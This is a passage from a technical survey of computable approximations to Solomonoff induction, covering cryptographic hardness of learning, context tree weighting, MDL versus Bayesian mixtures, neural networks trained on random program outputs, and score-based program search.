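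A fast algorithm for any task on the list yields one for the task below it. An extrapolator can learn a distribution because a series of independent samples is also a sequence, and its next block is a new sample. Getting from distribution learning to agnostic learning is harder because the learned program generates inputs and labels together, but we need a label for a particular input. We have to find random bits that would make the program generate that input, and then read the label that goes with it. Finding those bits again requires inverting a function, which a fast distribution learner would make possible because it would break the relevant one-way functions. PAC learning is the special case of agnostic learning in which the best circuit makes no errors. A heuristic learner can't simply run a PAC learner, because it can't ask for labels, so the proof of this step again works by breaking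 cryptography.

Even heuristic learning is impossible if one-way functions exist. They let us build pseudorandom functions, which are fast to compute with a secret key but look random to anyone without it. A learner is given some inputs and their labels under a randomly chosen key. If it predicts the label of a new input better than chance, it has distinguished the function from a truly random one, whose remaining labels are independent coin tosses.

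Without one-way functions, by contrast, heuristic learning becomes possible, as Avrim Blum and colleagues showed in 1993. A program that picks a labelling rule and some inputs at random, then prints the inputs followed by their labels, would be a pseudorandom generator if no fast test could distinguish the labels from coin tosses. Pseudorandom generators cannot exist without one-way functions, so there must be such a test, and Yao's argument turns it into a predictor of the next label.

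### Old data as advice, recent data as context

By one of the survey's theorems, extrapolation takes polynomial time if some fast algorithm can take any string x and any time limit t and return a number between K(x) and K^t(x), with a margin of about log n bits for a string of length n. The algorithm only has to estimate how short a program for x could be, without producing one. Such an algorithm would exist if P = NP, or even if NP problems were easy on almost all inputs. No such algorithm exists if one-way functions exist, because its estimates would distinguish pseudorandom strings from random ones.

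The method replaces the universal prior with a time-limited version, Q_t, which is the distribution of outputs when we feed random bits to a universal computer and stop it after t steps. The obvious way to predict is to restrict Q_t to outputs that begin with the data so far and sample what comes next. But the known method for sampling takes time exponential in the computational depth of the data,

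log(1/Q_t(x)) − K(x).

A string's depth is roughly the number of extra bits its description needs if the program that produces the string must also run fast. Random strings have little depth, because even a slow program can't compress them. Simple repetitive strings also have little depth, because their short programs are already fast. A list of the answers to 1,000 hard yes-or-no puzzles can have a depth of nearly 1,000 bits, because a short program could work out the answers over many centuries, but a fast one has to store them.

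If a source uses such a list, the obvious method needs a fast program that reproduces all the data, including the answers. Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima avoid this by dividing the data into large blocks. The computer may read all the earlier blocks as advice, without having to reproduce them. Its output only has to start with the context, which is the beginning of the current block. Once the 1,000 answers have appeared in an earlier block, the program for the current block can copy them.

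The sampling is fast because blocks have low depth on average. With high probability, data from an s-bit source have a total depth of at most about s bits. If we measure the depth of each block given the earlier ones, these depths add up to at most the total depth plus a term of order log t per block. With enough blocks, the average depth of a block is therefore of order log t, and time exponential in that depth is polynomial in t.

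Using everything as advice and leaving no context can make the predictions useless, because the program may need about log t bits at the start of each block to specify how to use the advice. If this takes 20 bits and a block contains one symbol, the overhead is 20 bits per symbol. Over 2,000 symbols, it is only 0.01 bits per symbol. The blocks therefore have to be long enough to keep the overhead per symbol small, but short enough that the context stays easy to handle.

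The fast method needs more data than Solomonoff induction without a time limit. Suppose the source has a 1,000-bit description and produces one bit at a time, and we want predictions within 0.1 of the true probabilities at 90 per cent of positions. Solomonoff induction needs about a million bits, ignoring constant factors, while the general bound for the fast method is about 10^14 bits. A simpler argument for a fixed failure rate gives a figure close to a million, and the survey lists improving the general bound as an open problem.

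### Learning labels without predicting the data

Even if one-way functions exist, a learner can still do well on data it can't predict. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) study a game with T rounds. In each round, the learner sees an input, guesses its yes-or-no label, and then sees the correct label. Any process can generate the inputs, with any dependence between them, as long as some program can sample the first T inputs in a polynomial number of steps, p(T). The learner isn't told which process generates the inputs.

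The labels are more restricted, because they come from one fixed function that is chosen before the data and belongs to a known class. The class has a fixed VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible combination. For example, rules that answer "yes" above some cut-off have VC dimension 1. The learner can also call a subroutine that takes any set of labelled examples and finds a member of the class that fits them, if there is one.

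Under these assumptions, one algorithm learns the labels for every such process in time polynomial in T^d and p(T). The expected number of mistakes is at most of the order of

d log T + d · K² · 2^K,

where K is the length of the shortest program that samples the process within the time limit. The average number of mistakes per round therefore tends to zero.

The algorithm first draws sample inputs from a time-limited universal distribution, which is easy because it only requires running a universal computer on random bits. A class of VC dimension d can label N inputs in at most about N^d ways. The algorithm lists all these labellings and fits a function to each. During the game, it chooses among the functions at random according to their weights and lowers the weights of those that make mistakes. It never has to predict the next input. The universal distribution gives the real process a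 share of at least about 1/(K² · 2^K), so some function on the list that does very well on simulated inputs also does reasonably well on real ones.

Voitovych and colleagues compare the result to Levin search, and it has a similar weakness. For a process with a 20-bit description, K² · 2^K is about 400 million. At 75 bits, about the length of Silva's Rule 30 program, it is about 2 × 10^26, so the guarantee is meaningless for any realistic number of rounds. A slower algorithm reduces the second term to d · K, but takes time exponential in T. The factor T^d is also large, reaching 10^30 with 1,000 rounds and d = 10.

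Learners that only draw complete sequences from a simulator need the labels to come from the class. Voitovych and colleagues prove that if the labelling function lies outside the class, such a learner can be forced to make more mistakes than the best member of the class, by an amount proportional to T, even for cut-off rules and a perfect simulator. A simulator that could continue the actual data would remove both this problem and the factor T^d. For the universal distribution, though, continuing the data would again require estimating time-bounded complexity, which is hard if one-way functions exist.

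Continuing the data is easy for some families of processes, such as linear dynamical systems, in which each state is an unknown matrix times the previous state, plus random noise. Voitovych and colleagues construct a fast simulator that covers all stable systems of this kind, and use it to learn even when no function in the class fits the labels perfectly.

### What the hardness results leave open

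The hardness results show that no fast learner succeeds on every source or every circuit, but a practical learner needs to succeed only on the tasks it is given. Goldberg and colleagues see no contradiction between these results and the success of machine learning, because nobody has shown that the learners in use can handle unrestricted circuits or break standard cryptography. Real data contain some pseudorandom material, such as encrypted files. A predictor can treat such material as noise, and no other fast predictor will do noticeably better on it.

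Some restricted classes of functions have provably fast learners. A linear threshold function gives each input a weight and answers "yes" if the weighted sum is large enough. If any such function fits the examples, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. Fixed-depth circuits that also have gates for checking divisibility by a fixed prime take only slightly more than polynomial time to learn, if the learner can ask for labels.

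Restricting the class of models doesn't always make learning efficient. In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, Daniely and Vardi (2021) prove that even shallow ReLU networks are hard to learn, including on Gaussian inputs, assuming there are pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. ReLU units replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. An explanation of why training works in practice therefore has to identify which networks or which data make the search easy, as well as show that some small network fits the data.

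## Averaging over models, choosing one, or imitating the average

A learner that cannot sum over every program can instead average exactly over a smaller class, keep only the best model it finds, or train a neural network to reproduce the predictions of an average. Restricting the class removes the regret guarantee for every model left out. Choosing one model, or imitating the average imperfectly, weakens the guarantee even for models in the class. In the worst case, the error grows exponentially with the model's description length.

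### Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting (CTW), which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, averages over every rule that predicts the next bit from at most the last D bits.

Each rule is a tree with a probability at every leaf. To predict the next bit, we start at the root and branch on the last bit, then on the bit before it, and so on until we reach a leaf. In an example from *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), we reach a leaf after one step if the last bit was 1, and otherwise also branch on the bit before it. After 1110, the last bit is 0 and the bit before it is 1, which leads to a leaf that gives the next bit a 0.3 probability of being 1.

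CTW learns the leaf probabilities from the data. If a zeros and b ones have followed a leaf's context so far, the estimated probability of a 1 is

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

This formula is the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator. It differs from Laplace's rule only in adding ½ to each count instead of 1.

Small trees get more weight. We write a tree as a string of bits, with a 1 for each node that branches and a 0 for each leaf, omitting the 0 for leaves at the maximum depth D, where no branching is possible. A tree with a code of Γ bits has weight 2^(−Γ), and the weights of all the trees add up to 1. If D is 3, the example tree has the code 10100, so its weight is 1/32.

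A tree of depth at most d is either a single leaf or a branching node with two trees of depth at most d − 1 below it. The number of trees is therefore T(d) = 1 + T(d − 1)², with T(0) = 1, which gives 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 for depths 0 to 5. CTW averages over all 458,330 trees using one full tree of depth 5, which has 63 nodes.

Each node n of the full tree stores how many zeros and ones have followed its context. From these counts, CTW calculates KT(n), the probability that a KT estimator at that node would have given to all those bits. It then works upwards from the bottom, where P(n) = KT(n). At every other node,

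P(n) = ½ KT(n) + ½ P(n0) P(n1),

where n0 and n1 are the two nodes below n. The first term covers trees that stop at n, and the second covers trees that branch there.

The value at the root is exactly the weighted sum over all trees, which we can check by multiplying out the brackets. When the maximum depth D is 2, each of the root's children contributes a sum of two terms, so their product has four terms. Adding the root's own term gives five, one for each tree. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root, which is 6 of the 63 nodes when D is 5. The time per bit is therefore proportional to D, whereas going through the trees one by one would take time of order 2^(2^D).

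For the data 01010101 again, with D = 1 and the first bit used only as context, there are two trees, each with weight ½. The tree with one leaf ignores the previous bit and gives the remaining seven bits a probability of 5/2048. The tree with two leaves gives them 175/2048, because a 1 followed every 0 and a 0 followed every 1. The odds are now 35 to 1 in favour of the two-leaf tree, and CTW predicts that the next bit is 0 with a probability of about 86 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under Laplace's rule.

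CTW computes a true mixture, so the regret bound applies. Its regret relative to any tree with fixed leaf probabilities is at most the Γ bits of the tree's code plus the extra bits needed to learn the probabilities. Learning them takes at most ½ log z + 1 bits per leaf, where z is the average number of data bits per leaf. For a four-leaf tree and 1,000 bits of data, the total is at most about 27 bits.

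The guarantee does not cover rules that need a longer memory. Consider a sequence with a 1 at each perfect square (positions 1, 4, 9, 16, ...) and a 0 everywhere else. A short program prints it, so M's total log loss stays below a fixed limit. Once the gaps between 1s are longer than D bits, CTW's context before each 1 is all zeros, the same as before most of the 0s. CTW therefore gives each new 1 a low probability, and its total loss grows without limit.

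The agent MC-AIXI-CTW uses CTW in place of AIXI's sum over all programs. It keeps one context tree for each bit of its observations and rewards, and adds its own actions to the context without predicting them. Searching every possible future would take time exponential in the number of steps ahead, so the agent samples futures instead. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* proves that the agent's predictions converge if the environment follows fixed rules that depend on only a fixed number of recent steps, and the trees are deep enough. The expected total squared error then grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

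### Choosing one model by description length

Most learners keep one model instead of an average. Minimum description length (MDL) gives a rule for choosing it. For a model μ with prior weight w and data x, the two-part code first describes the model and then describes the data with the model's help. Its length is

log(1/w) + log(1/μ(x)),

and MDL picks the model that minimises this total. The second part is the model's total log loss. The same model also has the largest posterior weight, since minimising the sum is the same as maximising w · μ(x).

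Suppose there are two candidates, the 10-bit program that alternates forever and a fair coin with a 3-bit description. After 010101, the coin needs 3 + 6 = 9 bits and the alternating program needs 10, so MDL chooses the coin and gives the next 0 a probability of ½. After 01010101, the coin needs 11 bits, so MDL switches to the alternating program and predicts the next 0 with certainty. Under an average over the two candidates, the probability of a 0 rises more gradually, from 2/3 after six bits to 5/6 after eight.

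Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, calculate what selection can cost. They assume that the true source is in a countable class and has weight w, and they add up the expected squared errors over all possible symbols at every step. For the mixture, the total is at most ln(1/w). For MDL, the corresponding bound is

1/w + ln(1/w).

If the true source has a K-bit description and w is 2^(−K), the mixture's bound is linear in K and the MDL bound is exponential. For a 20-bit source, the mixture's total error is at most 14, while the MDL bound is about a million.

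This bound applies to what Poland and Hutter call dynamic MDL. For each possible next symbol, it finds the shortest description of the data with that symbol added, then compares the results. Static MDL chooses one model for the data so far and uses that model's prediction. It takes less computation and is more common, and its bound is 21/w. Poland and Hutter regard training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting as roughly a search for a static MDL model.

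They also give a simple case in which the error is that large. There are 1,024 models with equal weights, so each has a 10-bit description. The true source prints ones for ever. Each of the others prints a different number of ones, from 0 to 1,022, and then zeros for ever. At each of the first 1,023 steps, one model that fits the data so far predicts a 0, and its description is as short as the true source's. Dynamic MDL therefore gives 0 and 1 equal probabilities at each of these steps, for a total squared error of 511.5. The mixture instead gives each bit a probability proportional to the number of surviving models that predict it. At most steps, hundreds predict a 1 and only one predicts a 0, so the mixture's total squared error is only about 1.3.

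MDL's two-part code still compresses well in this example. Its length stays at 10 bits however many ones it describes. In general, the code is at most log(1/w) bits longer than the data's description under the true source, which is the same bound as for the mixture. A learner can therefore compress data well and still predict badly.

The exponential bound is often too pessimistic. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* also finds that the total error can still reach that order for independent draws from a single source, even with a class of biased coins. But in Poland and Hutter's coin example, the error falls in proportion to 1/n for a very long time, so the predictions are soon good enough for practical purposes. They report that this always happens for independent draws if the prior weights fall off quickly enough, and leave open whether a similar result holds for other sources.

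Static MDL can also have infinite expected log loss. Suppose the candidates are a fair coin and a coin that always lands 0, with equal weights, and the fair coin generates the data. If the first toss is 0, MDL selects "always 0" and assigns probability zero to a 1 on the next toss. The mixture always gives 1 a positive probability, because the fair coin keeps some weight.

Description lengths also appear in bounds on test error, and researchers have measured them for the weights of neural networks.

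### Ensembles

An ensemble recovers some of the averaging that is lost when a learner chooses a single model. The simplest kind trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their predicted probabilities. Because log(1/p) is a convex function of p, the log loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the members' log losses, though it may be higher than the best member's.

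Unlike a Bayesian mixture, such an ensemble doesn't usually reweight its members as data arrive. It also includes only the models that its training runs happened to find.

*Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (Barber, Young and colleagues, 2025) averages over hypotheses written by the language model GPT-4. It uses Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles about inferring how one small coloured grid turns into another. GPT-4 proposes six rules for each puzzle. The method weights each rule by its simplicity times its accuracy on the examples, then adds up the weights behind each possible colour for each cell. It spreads its probabilities more evenly than ordinary Bayesian averaging with equal prior weights, and Barber and colleagues judge its confidence to be better calibrated.

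That difference is weak evidence about program-length priors. The simplicity score falls linearly from 1 for the shortest rule to 0 for the longest, so the longest of the six rules never counts. The accuracy score is the fraction of cells that are correct, so one wrong cell in a 25-cell grid lowers it by 4 per cent. In the Bayesian comparison, if we assume an error rate of 5 per cent and ten colours, one wrong cell divides a rule's weight by 171. The accuracy score's milder penalty for errors could explain the more even spread on its own. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not universal, since no weighting can recover a correct rule that GPT-4 failed to propose.

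### Training a network to imitate the average

A network can learn to predict like a mixture without listing the mixture's models. We repeatedly draw a source with probability equal to its prior weight, generate a sequence from it, and train the network to predict each symbol under log loss. If two-thirds of the training sequences that begin with 010101 continue with a 0, the best prediction is to give 0 a probability of 2/3, which is also what the mixture predicts. More generally, the expected log loss of any predictor equals the mixture's loss plus a term that measures how far the predictor is from the mixture. A perfectly trained network with enough capacity would therefore reproduce the mixture's predictions.

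Most of the computation happens during training. Afterwards, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new sequence only through its memory of the symbols it has seen so far.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues applied this idea to random programs. They wrote a small universal language with seven instructions, generated random programs in it, and stopped each run after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. Training used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. They compared five kinds of network, including Transformers and LSTMs. Transformers, which underlie today's language models, can draw on any earlier symbol directly, while LSTMs process symbols one at a time and carry a memory forward.

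Short random programs are mostly uninteresting, so the researchers adjusted the probabilities of the instructions, which raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. They proved that the prior stays universal if the adjusted distribution is computable, gives every program some probability, and makes a program's probability shrink to zero as its length grows. The adjusted distribution is the universal prior of some other universal computer.

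The clearest test replaced program outputs with sequences from random context trees of depth up to 24, because CTW gives the exact mixture for these. The largest Transformers and LSTMs trained on these sequences matched CTW's regret over 256 steps. No exact answer is available for program outputs, so the networks trained on them were compared with an upper bound on the loss, calculated from a shortened version of the program that generated each sequence. Their loss was below this bound, but the bound is loose. Transformers trained on program outputs also did somewhat better than chance on algorithmic tasks such as reversing a string.

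On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, Transformers did badly, while LSTMs still did well on the context-tree data. The exact mixture would still predict well at that length. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal learner for this kind of training. The distribution that the programs come from is unknown, so the learner keeps a prior over possible distributions as well as over programs. It is as incomputable as Solomonoff induction.

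### Imitation errors on rare sources

Training never makes a network match the mixture exactly. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) analyzes the effect of a small imitation error. Suppose a network's expected total log loss on the training distribution is within η bits of the mixture's. Then the extra squared error, averaged over sources by prior weight, is at most about 0.69η, but for a single source with a K-bit description it can be of order η · 2^K.

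The proof uses an opening string that is rare in training. Suppose the mixture gives this string a probability of 2^(−30), and one source always begins with it. Suppose also that a network matches the mixture everywhere except after this string, where it predicts ½ for each of the next million bits. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit of loss, but only in about one training sequence per billion, so the total increase in training loss is under 0.001 bits. On the source that always begins with the string, however, the network's predictions are no better than chance for a million bits.

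The factor 2^K also appears in the MDL bound, but here it multiplies the imitation error η, which more training can reduce. Changing the training distribution also helps. If an important family of sources makes up a fraction λ of the training data, the average extra error on that family is at most of order log(1/λ) + η/λ. When λ is 1 per cent, η is multiplied by about 100, however rare the family was under the original prior.

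Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, change the distribution automatically. Two Transformers start from random weights. One, the generator, writes programs for a universal machine, and the other, the learner, trains to predict their outputs. The generator's reward is high when training on an output would change the learner's weights along the line in which they have moved over the second half of training so far. Rewarding the generator for outputs that are hard to predict would encourage random bytes, which teach the learner nothing.

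The researchers tested the learner on text, images, music, speech and DNA without training it on any of them. Its loss on most of these fell predictably with more computation, and an ensemble of separately trained learners did better still. Networks trained on programs from a fixed universal prior improved much more slowly. They also showed little ability to learn new tasks from examples, while the self-play learner reached almost 100 per cent accuracy on tasks such as reversing a string.

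The fixed prior rarely produces structured data. Among 164 million programs drawn from it, Cowsik and colleagues found arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. The generator produced all of these by round 512, whereas random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. They have not tested whether these sequences cause the better results on natural data.

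All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters. The researchers used validation loss on text and DNA to choose the training settings, so natural data had a small indirect influence. Training on outputs from a hand-written family of grammars worked better for text and code but worse for images and sound. Self-play also can't supply facts about the world. Cowsik and colleagues build on earlier work by Peter Bloem, who found that training on the outputs of random computations improves predictions of real data as models grow and speeds up later training on such data.

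### Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction

Language models are networks trained under log loss to predict the next piece of text, using data from many sources. They can adapt to a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that this adaptability could be a sign that the models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, and Ebtekar and colleagues see preliminary evidence for a similar view of frontier AI systems. Young and Witbrock propose treating Transformers as bounded approximations to Solomonoff induction, and Wan and Mei argue that minimising a language model's loss approximates the universal prior.

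Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject these claims, arguing that predictive success is "compatible with, but not diagnostic of, Solomonoff-like induction". Log loss rewards a model for matching whatever distribution supplies its training data, and it does not give a program of length L a weight of 2^(−L). Good compression does not prove that a model performs Solomonoff induction either, because ordinary file compressors exploit repeated strings without considering programs.

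They apply the same argument to Wan and Mei's construction, which makes a program that prints a string by combining a language model with a compressed code for that string. Lowering the model's loss shortens the program and so raises its weight in the universal prior. But this gives only a lower bound on the string's universal probability. The model's predictions match Solomonoff's only if all other programs for the string contribute little. Wan and Mei's later version assumes that the two probabilities are close.

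The objection to inferring Solomonoff induction from log loss alone is sound. In the experiments with random programs, the universal weighting came from the training data, and minimizing log loss only made the network copy it. For language models, the claim therefore depends on whether human text and the network's own inductive bias together lead to a similar weighting, and a low loss on text doesn't show whether they do.

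Zenil and colleagues also report a direct test on 26 versions of open language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. The models predicted digit sequences generated by a known class of programs. A mixture that gives the KT estimator a weight of 0.10 can never have a total log loss more than 3.32 bits (log₂ 10) above the estimator's. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the estimator, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst 128 bits. Over 256 digits, the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while the gap kept growing for others.

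The researchers chose the weight of 0.10, and Solomonoff induction doesn't require it. A mixture that gives the estimator a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192 should produce a steady gap of 7 to 13 bits, so the three best models are consistent with such a mixture. The models whose losses kept growing are harder to reconcile with one, although we can't tell from 256 digits whether the growth would continue. Zenil and colleagues exempt newer systems such as Fable and Astra from their verdict because they regard these systems as combining neural networks with explicit model-building.

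In a smaller experiment, predictors received the first 16 bits of a sequence and were scored on their guesses for the next 64. CTW got 54 per cent right, about the same as a small Transformer trained on those 16 bits, although CTW's log loss on the next bit was far lower (0.81 against 6.89). An equal-weighted average over the rules that fitted the data got 75 per cent, and an average weighted by program length got 65 per cent. The averages had an advantage because their class of rules contained the true ones. CTW's log loss was also unimpressive, since always predicting ½ would score 1 in bits or 0.69 in natural logarithms. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a predictor can compress well but extrapolate poorly. The MDL example with 1,024 models shows this more clearly.

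Zenil and colleagues propose a more decisive test, using sequences that ordinary compressors shrink by the same amount but whose shortest programs differ in length. If a language model approximates Solomonoff induction, its predictions should reflect that difference.

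## Searching program space by score and by learned guidance

A learner whose class of programs is too large to list needs another way to find good ones. One approach is to change a program, score the result by how well it fits the data, and use the score to decide what to try next. This works if partly right programs score better than wrong ones; otherwise, it can take as long as trying every candidate. Other methods use knowledge from earlier problems, or work out part of the program without using the score. They can be much faster, but only on problems that fit their knowledge or assumptions.

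### Random changes and a score

Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs. In each round, it makes new programs by randomly changing an existing one or combining parts of two, then scores them and uses the better ones to produce most of the next round.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) keeps one program at a time and proposes a random change to it. Suppose the score is the total length of MDL's two-part code. If the search proposes each change as often as its reverse, the usual rule is to accept every change that shortens the total, and to accept a change that lengthens it by Δ bits with probability

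2^(−Δ).

A change that worsens the score by 3 bits is accepted one time in eight, and one that worsens it by 20 bits about one time in a million. If the changes can lead from any program to any other, MCMC in the long run visits each program in proportion to its posterior weight. It can therefore estimate a mixture as well as find a single model, but reaching those proportions may take exponentially long.

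Simulated annealing uses the same rule with a temperature T, which makes the acceptance probability 2^(−Δ/T). At a temperature of 10, the search accepts a 20-bit increase one time in four. It starts at a high temperature, which lets it cross stretches of bad programs, and then lowers T until it accepts almost only improvements.

For the data 01010101, suppose MCMC has reached the 18-bit program that stores all eight bits. The program that alternates 0 and 1 is 8 bits shorter, but small edits may not lead there directly. Deleting some of the stored bits makes the program print wrong bits, and adding a loop only makes it longer until the stored bits are gone. If every route starts with a change that raises the total to 28 bits, the search accepts such a change on average only once in 1,024 proposals, and may then undo it.

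A combination lock with four wheels shows how much the score matters. If each wheel clicks at its correct digit, we need at most 40 tries, compared with up to 10,000 if the lock gives no sign until all four wheels are right.

### Coupling width

Silva measures this difference for programs. A candidate program has a fixed control structure and some open choices, called fields, such as which operation to perform at a step or which register (a storage slot for one number) to read. Each field has d possible values. The search can propose any values for the fields, but it learns about a candidate only from its score, the number of data symbols it reproduces. Levin search, evolutionary search, simulated annealing and MCMC over programs all work this way.

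We define coupling relative to a low-scoring baseline program. A set of fields is coupled if changing only some of them never affects the score, but some change to all of them at once raises it. The coupling width k is the size of the largest coupled set. If every wheel starts wrong, k is 1 for the lock that clicks and 4 for the silent lock.

A lower bound on the search follows from an argument about an adversary:

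1. Only a combination that changes all k coupled fields can raise the score. There are (d − 1)^k such combinations, and every other setting of these fields scores the same as the baseline.
2. Suppose that m of the combinations raise the score, and that an adversary may put off deciding which ones. While at least m of them remain untested, the adversary can answer every test with the baseline score without contradicting an earlier answer.
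3. A deterministic search therefore needs at least (d − 1)^k − m + 1 tests in the worst case. Random choices help only a little. If the m improving combinations lie in random places, every search needs of the order of (d − 1)^k / m tests on average.

Silva's machine has eight registers, which leaves seven alternatives for each register choice. Five coupled register choices with a single solution therefore give 7⁵, or 16,807, combinations. Each choice of operation has 53 alternatives to doing nothing, so five coupled operation choices give about 418 million combinations.

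The bound covers the worst score function with a given coupling width, and a particular target may be much easier. Silva also constructs a family of programs for which we can calculate exactly how much work the best score-only search needs. In one case, each of 20 fields has a hidden value of 0 or 1, and the search starts with every field at a third setting that is always wrong. The program starts with a total of 1. At each of 20 steps, it doubles the total and subtracts the value of the next field, and it prints the total after every k steps. A candidate's score therefore depends on how many consecutive blocks of k fields, starting from the first, are entirely right.

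A block has 2^k possible settings, so the best search makes (2^k − 1)/2 wrong guesses about it on average. With 20/k blocks and one final correct query, the expected total is

1 + (20/k) · (2^k − 1)/2.

| Coupling width | Number of blocks | Expected queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 63 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1 | about 524,000 |

The fields, registers and operations are the same in every row. Only the number of intermediate results that the program prints is different.

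A method that reads the data directly needs hardly any search at any width. The last total in each cycle is 2²⁰ minus the hidden values read as a binary number. If that total is 1,048,571, the binary number is 5, or 101, so the hidden values are seventeen 0s followed by 1, 0 and 1.

### The conservation law

We can also make a search easier by re-encoding the problem so that fewer fields are coupled. If a silent lock opens at 7392, we could add a button that sets the wheels to 7392. The search would then need one press, but whoever designed the button had to know the combination. Silva proves a general version of this trade-off for a sequence s of N symbols:

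(bits to describe the re-encoding) + log₂(tests still needed) ≥ c · K(s) − O(log N),

where c = log(d − 1) / log d and the last term grows no faster than log N. For the choice of operations, d is 54 and c is 0.995. Each bit of structure can thus at most halve the remaining search. If the shortest program has 60 bits, a re-encoding that takes 20 bits to describe still leaves about 2⁴⁰ tests, or a trillion, ignoring the logarithmic term. With no added structure, the bound approaches 2^K(s) as the instruction set grows. This matches Levin's upper bound apart from the program's running time.

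The law holds only under strict conditions:

- The score records only whether a candidate reproduces the whole sequence.
- Exactly one setting of the fields does so, and describing it takes as many bits as picking one candidate out of the whole search space.
- The control structure and the choice of registers take only about log N bits to describe.
- The re-encoding has limited size, preserves the scores and the coupling structure, and creates no new solutions.

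Silva leaves open whether the law holds under re-encodings that multiply the solutions. The first condition also excludes the partial credit for partial success that evolutionary search relies on. With a graded score and a coupling width of 1, search effort can fall far below the law's bound without any added knowledge. The law also includes only the bits needed to describe a helpful re-encoding, and finding one may take a long search.

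### Structure in place of search

Silva's system, OMNIS, combines score-based search with built-in knowledge about several kinds of program. Silva tested it on 3,914 candidate sequences from cellular automata, the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and variants of the Collatz problem, allowing ten minutes for each. To succeed on a sequence, OMNIS had to find a program shorter than the observed data and correctly predict every term in a held-out block. It made each prediction by combining the outputs of all the fitting programs that the search had recorded, weighted as in Solomonoff induction.

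OMNIS succeeded on 2,383 candidates, or 61 per cent, but many of them were duplicates. The 256 simplest cellular automata, for instance, produce only 35 different sequences. The system solved 606 of the 2,095 distinct targets, or 29 per cent, which is a better measure of its range.

The successes are unlikely to be due to chance, because a random continuation would have matched each prediction with a probability of at most 2⁻²⁰. As a control, Silva shuffled the terms of 321 sequences from the same populations, and OMNIS reported no success on any of the 201 in which shuffling destroyed the order. But Silva had developed the system on 14 reference targets, some of which, including Rule 30 and the Fibonacci sequence, were also in the test set.

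Some candidates passed only one of the two tests, compression and prediction. On 17, the system compressed the data but predicted wrongly, and on 27 it predicted correctly with a program no shorter than the data. One of the 27 was whether n has an odd or even number of divisors, where the program was 0.45 bits over the limit. With a larger alphabet, the same 104 terms contained more information, and a program of 97.7 bits passed both tests.

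The timings fit the exponential bound but are only a weak test of it. No success came in the last 13 seconds of the ten minutes, and very few failures came between the slowest successes and the time limit. Silva notes that the system's internal deadlines also affect this pattern. Longer programs took longer to find mainly because the methods that find them run later.

About 88 per cent of the successes came from two specialised methods. One looks for short rules that compute each term from earlier terms. The other looks for rules that act on the digits of a term's position. A further 6 per cent came from backward propagation, which takes a list of operations and, starting from the output, connects each operation's inputs to the nearest earlier operations that could have produced them. This leaves a limited number of complete programs to test. For a fixed list of operations, the running time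 grows only in proportion to the length of the data.

Backward propagation gains this speed by leaving out many possible outputs. Suppose a list of operations has 40 independent connections, each with two possible sources, and every combination gives a different output. There are then about a trillion possible outputs. If backward propagation builds a million candidates, it can reach at most one output in a million. Silva proves that the method misses almost all the outputs a program structure can produce when it has enough free connections. Outputs with short descriptions might be easier to reach, and Silva leaves open whether backward propagation misses most of those too. If one-way functions exist, every polynomial-time method must miss some short, fast programs.

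### Libraries and proposal networks

OMNIS starts from scratch on each sequence, but a search can also learn from problems it has already solved. LODA, a project that has collected programs for roughly 150,000 OEIS sequences, lets new programs call existing ones and creates some candidates by mutating existing programs. Thibault Gauthier and Josef Urban's system trains its search policy on the programs it has found for other sequences.

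DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, searched for programs that solved a set of tasks, then saved recurring pieces of their code in a library. Later programs could use each piece as a single instruction. DreamCoder also trained a neural network to predict from a task's examples which instructions the solution would need. It generated some of the training tasks by running random programs built from its library.

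A library shortens some programs and lengthens others. Suppose a language has 54 instructions, so each choice takes 5.75 bits. A program of 25 instructions, including a 10-instruction routine that occurs twice, takes 144 bits. If we add the routine and nine others to the language, it has 64 instructions and each choice takes 6 bits, but the program needs only seven choices, or 42 bits. A 25-instruction program that uses none of the new routines grows from 144 bits to 150, and an exhaustive search for it takes about 70 times as long.

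A proposal network changes the order of the search. If it gives the right program a probability of q, at most 1/q programs can be equally or more probable, so trying programs from the most probable down finds the right one within 1/q attempts. The 54-instruction language has about 2 × 10¹⁷ possible programs of ten instructions. If the network gives the right instruction a probability of one half at each step, the search needs at most 1,024 attempts. But if it gives one of the ten right instructions a probability of one in a million and the other nine still get one half, the limit rises to about 500 million.

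In both cases, the learner replaces its original weighting of programs with one fitted to earlier problems. The new inductive bias helps if the next problem resembles the earlier ones.

### Language models that revise programs

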